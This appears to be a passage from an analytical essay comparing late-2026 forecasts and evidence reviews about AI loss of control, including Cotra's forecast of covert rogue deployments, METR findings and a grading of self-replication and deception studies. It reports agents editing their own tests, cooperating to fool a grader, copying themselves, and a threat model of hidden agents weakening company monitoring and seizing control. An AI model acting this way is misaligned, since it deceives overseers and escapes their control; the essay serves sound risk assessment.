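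When METR and Anthropic both call a risk low, readers mostly have to trust that judgment because they can't see the best evidence for it. Companies do have legitimate secrets, and describing a monitor's weaknesses in detail could help someone exploit them.

### Forecasts about different things

In late August, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Cotra predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would likely be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. That period ends in late February 2027 and is not yet over. The forecast goes further than METR's finding in May, which concerned small deployments that a company could remove if it tried.

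Cotra's argument is based on how quickly the misbehavior had changed. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating was one agent editing its own tests. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on ways to fool a grader. Cotra thinks another increase of that size in cooperation, ambition and deception could give agents a strong motive to stay hidden, and expects their capabilities to keep growing very quickly.

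Cotra then describes how such a deployment might grow. The hidden agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, stronger models. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents might gain control of the company and the development of its later models. Cotra considers this plausible, a weaker claim than the one about the first step. Each later step could fail. For example, if there were four later steps and each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 24%.

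One objection is that a jump between two points is weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI considers the July incident an outlier, and companies can remove some of the conditions behind it, such as impossible test tasks. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. If this slowdown delays stronger models, the forecast could miss its date partly because people acted on warnings like it. The forecast could also come true unnoticed, because it concerns what agents will be able to do, and an agent can have an ability for months before using it.

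The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 was more reassuring. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents still lacked the capacity to operate autonomously for long periods, which a serious loss of control would require. This looks less reassuring in December, because agents have since worked through the night on ordinary coding jobs, and those in the July attack kept a project going for days by leaving notes for one another. But none of them had to keep working for weeks while capable people searched for them, so agents may still lack part of that capacity.

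The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

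These dates are compatible with Cotra's. The milestone covers "every" occupation, so AI must master even the hardest one to reach it. An agent could hide on a server without being a better judge or therapist than nine out of ten professionals. The question's assumption also makes the dates earlier. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of the milestone by 2050 and a 60% chance this century would answer 2050 under that assumption, because 30% is half of 60%, but would give a later median without it.

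In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Unlike many forecasters, they think human and organizational change will determine how soon AI's effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's finding that agents were good at software projects but poor at stealth fits this pattern well.

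Slow organizational change can both help and hurt containment. A hospital that takes five years to adopt agents gives them few opportunities in the meantime. But organizations that are slow to adopt agents may also be slow to install patches, which leaves their computers open to agents run by others. The argument that organizations change slowly is least reassuring for AI companies, the kind of company Cotra's forecast is about. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff already use its coding agent.

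| Source | Question | Answer | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | What do agents lack for a serious loss of control? | Long autonomous operation, among other things | As of February 2026 |
| METR | Could agents inside AI companies start a rogue deployment? | Plausibly a small one, not a highly robust one | February to March 2026 |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | Was catastrophic risk from misaligned Anthropic models low? | Yes, mainly because capabilities were limited | As of July 2026 |
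| Cotra | Will agents be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment? | Likely | By late February 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | When will AI beat top professionals in all mainly non-physical work? | 2047 to 2050, if this century | This century |
| Kapoor and colleagues | What will set the pace of AI's effects? | Mostly human and organizational change | No date |

The six answers do not contradict each other, but they differ on how much to worry in the next year or two. Only METR and Cotra made predictions that events could test that soon.

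### Grading the experiments

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including replication, strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its situation). It makes no forecast. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This is broader than a containment failure, because an agent can behave unpredictably without leaving its sandbox.

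Three of the researchers independently scored each study against each property it covered. They asked whether the study measured the property, whether it covered all the important parts, and whether the result would apply outside the experiment. They scored each answer as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority score counted. A single insufficient score made the evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary scores made the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found against it. Mostly reasonable scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

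These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely. Six of the eight properties received that grade, while situational awareness received "weakly implausible" and replication received "speculative." None of the 25 pairings of a study with a property received a reasonable score for how well the findings apply outside the experiment.

The sample included only two studies of replication. The Fudan study counted as weak evidence for the ability to replicate and AISI's RepliBench as weak evidence against it, so the result counted as speculative under the rules.

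The two studies conflict less than this grade suggests. The Fudan study gave agents a login and an easy place to put the copy, and several succeeded. RepliBench also tested whether agents could get past identity checks and realistic defences, and they often failed at these tasks. An agent could easily succeed in the Fudan setup and still fail these harder tests. If Uuk and colleagues had graded "copying onto an available machine" and "surviving on strangers' machines" separately, they might have found weak evidence for the first ability and weak evidence against the second. They acknowledge that the studies are complementary, but their rules combine them into a single verdict.

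The sample also leaves out every experiment from 2026. Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 but stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not grade Palisade's tests of hacking and copying, the Toronto worm or Anthropic's work on cheap hardware. They might have excluded the Toronto experiment anyway, because they left out most studies that used only one model.

If Palisade's experiment and one other had earned the same grade as Fudan's, three studies would support replication and one would count against it, which would probably raise its rating to weakly plausible. Even excellent new experiments could not raise it to highly plausible, because the rules don't allow that rating while any study points weakly the other way. RepliBench's result would count against replication indefinitely, although AISI tested models that are now well out of date. That rule makes sense for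 a fixed fact, such as whether a drug works, but not for an ability that grows with each new model.

Situational awareness has the same problem. The only study in the sample rated "highly" found evidence against it, using models from 2025. Bengio and colleagues and METR's staff have since reported that models are getting better at recognizing tests. Uuk and colleagues found that this grade depended more than any other on who was scoring. The property would go from highly implausible to weakly plausible if a more generous reader replaced a stricter one.

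Uuk and colleagues also doubt that researchers can ever produce high-quality evidence about the most dangerous abilities. To show convincingly that an agent can spread across the internet, somebody would have to let it try on other people's computers. Responsible experiments stay in closed networks, so they will keep receiving cautionary scores for realism even if the danger is real. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for loss of control as for risks that are easier to study. They recommend more realistic tests and incident reporting after release, but warn that the worst failures might go undetected or be impossible to reverse.
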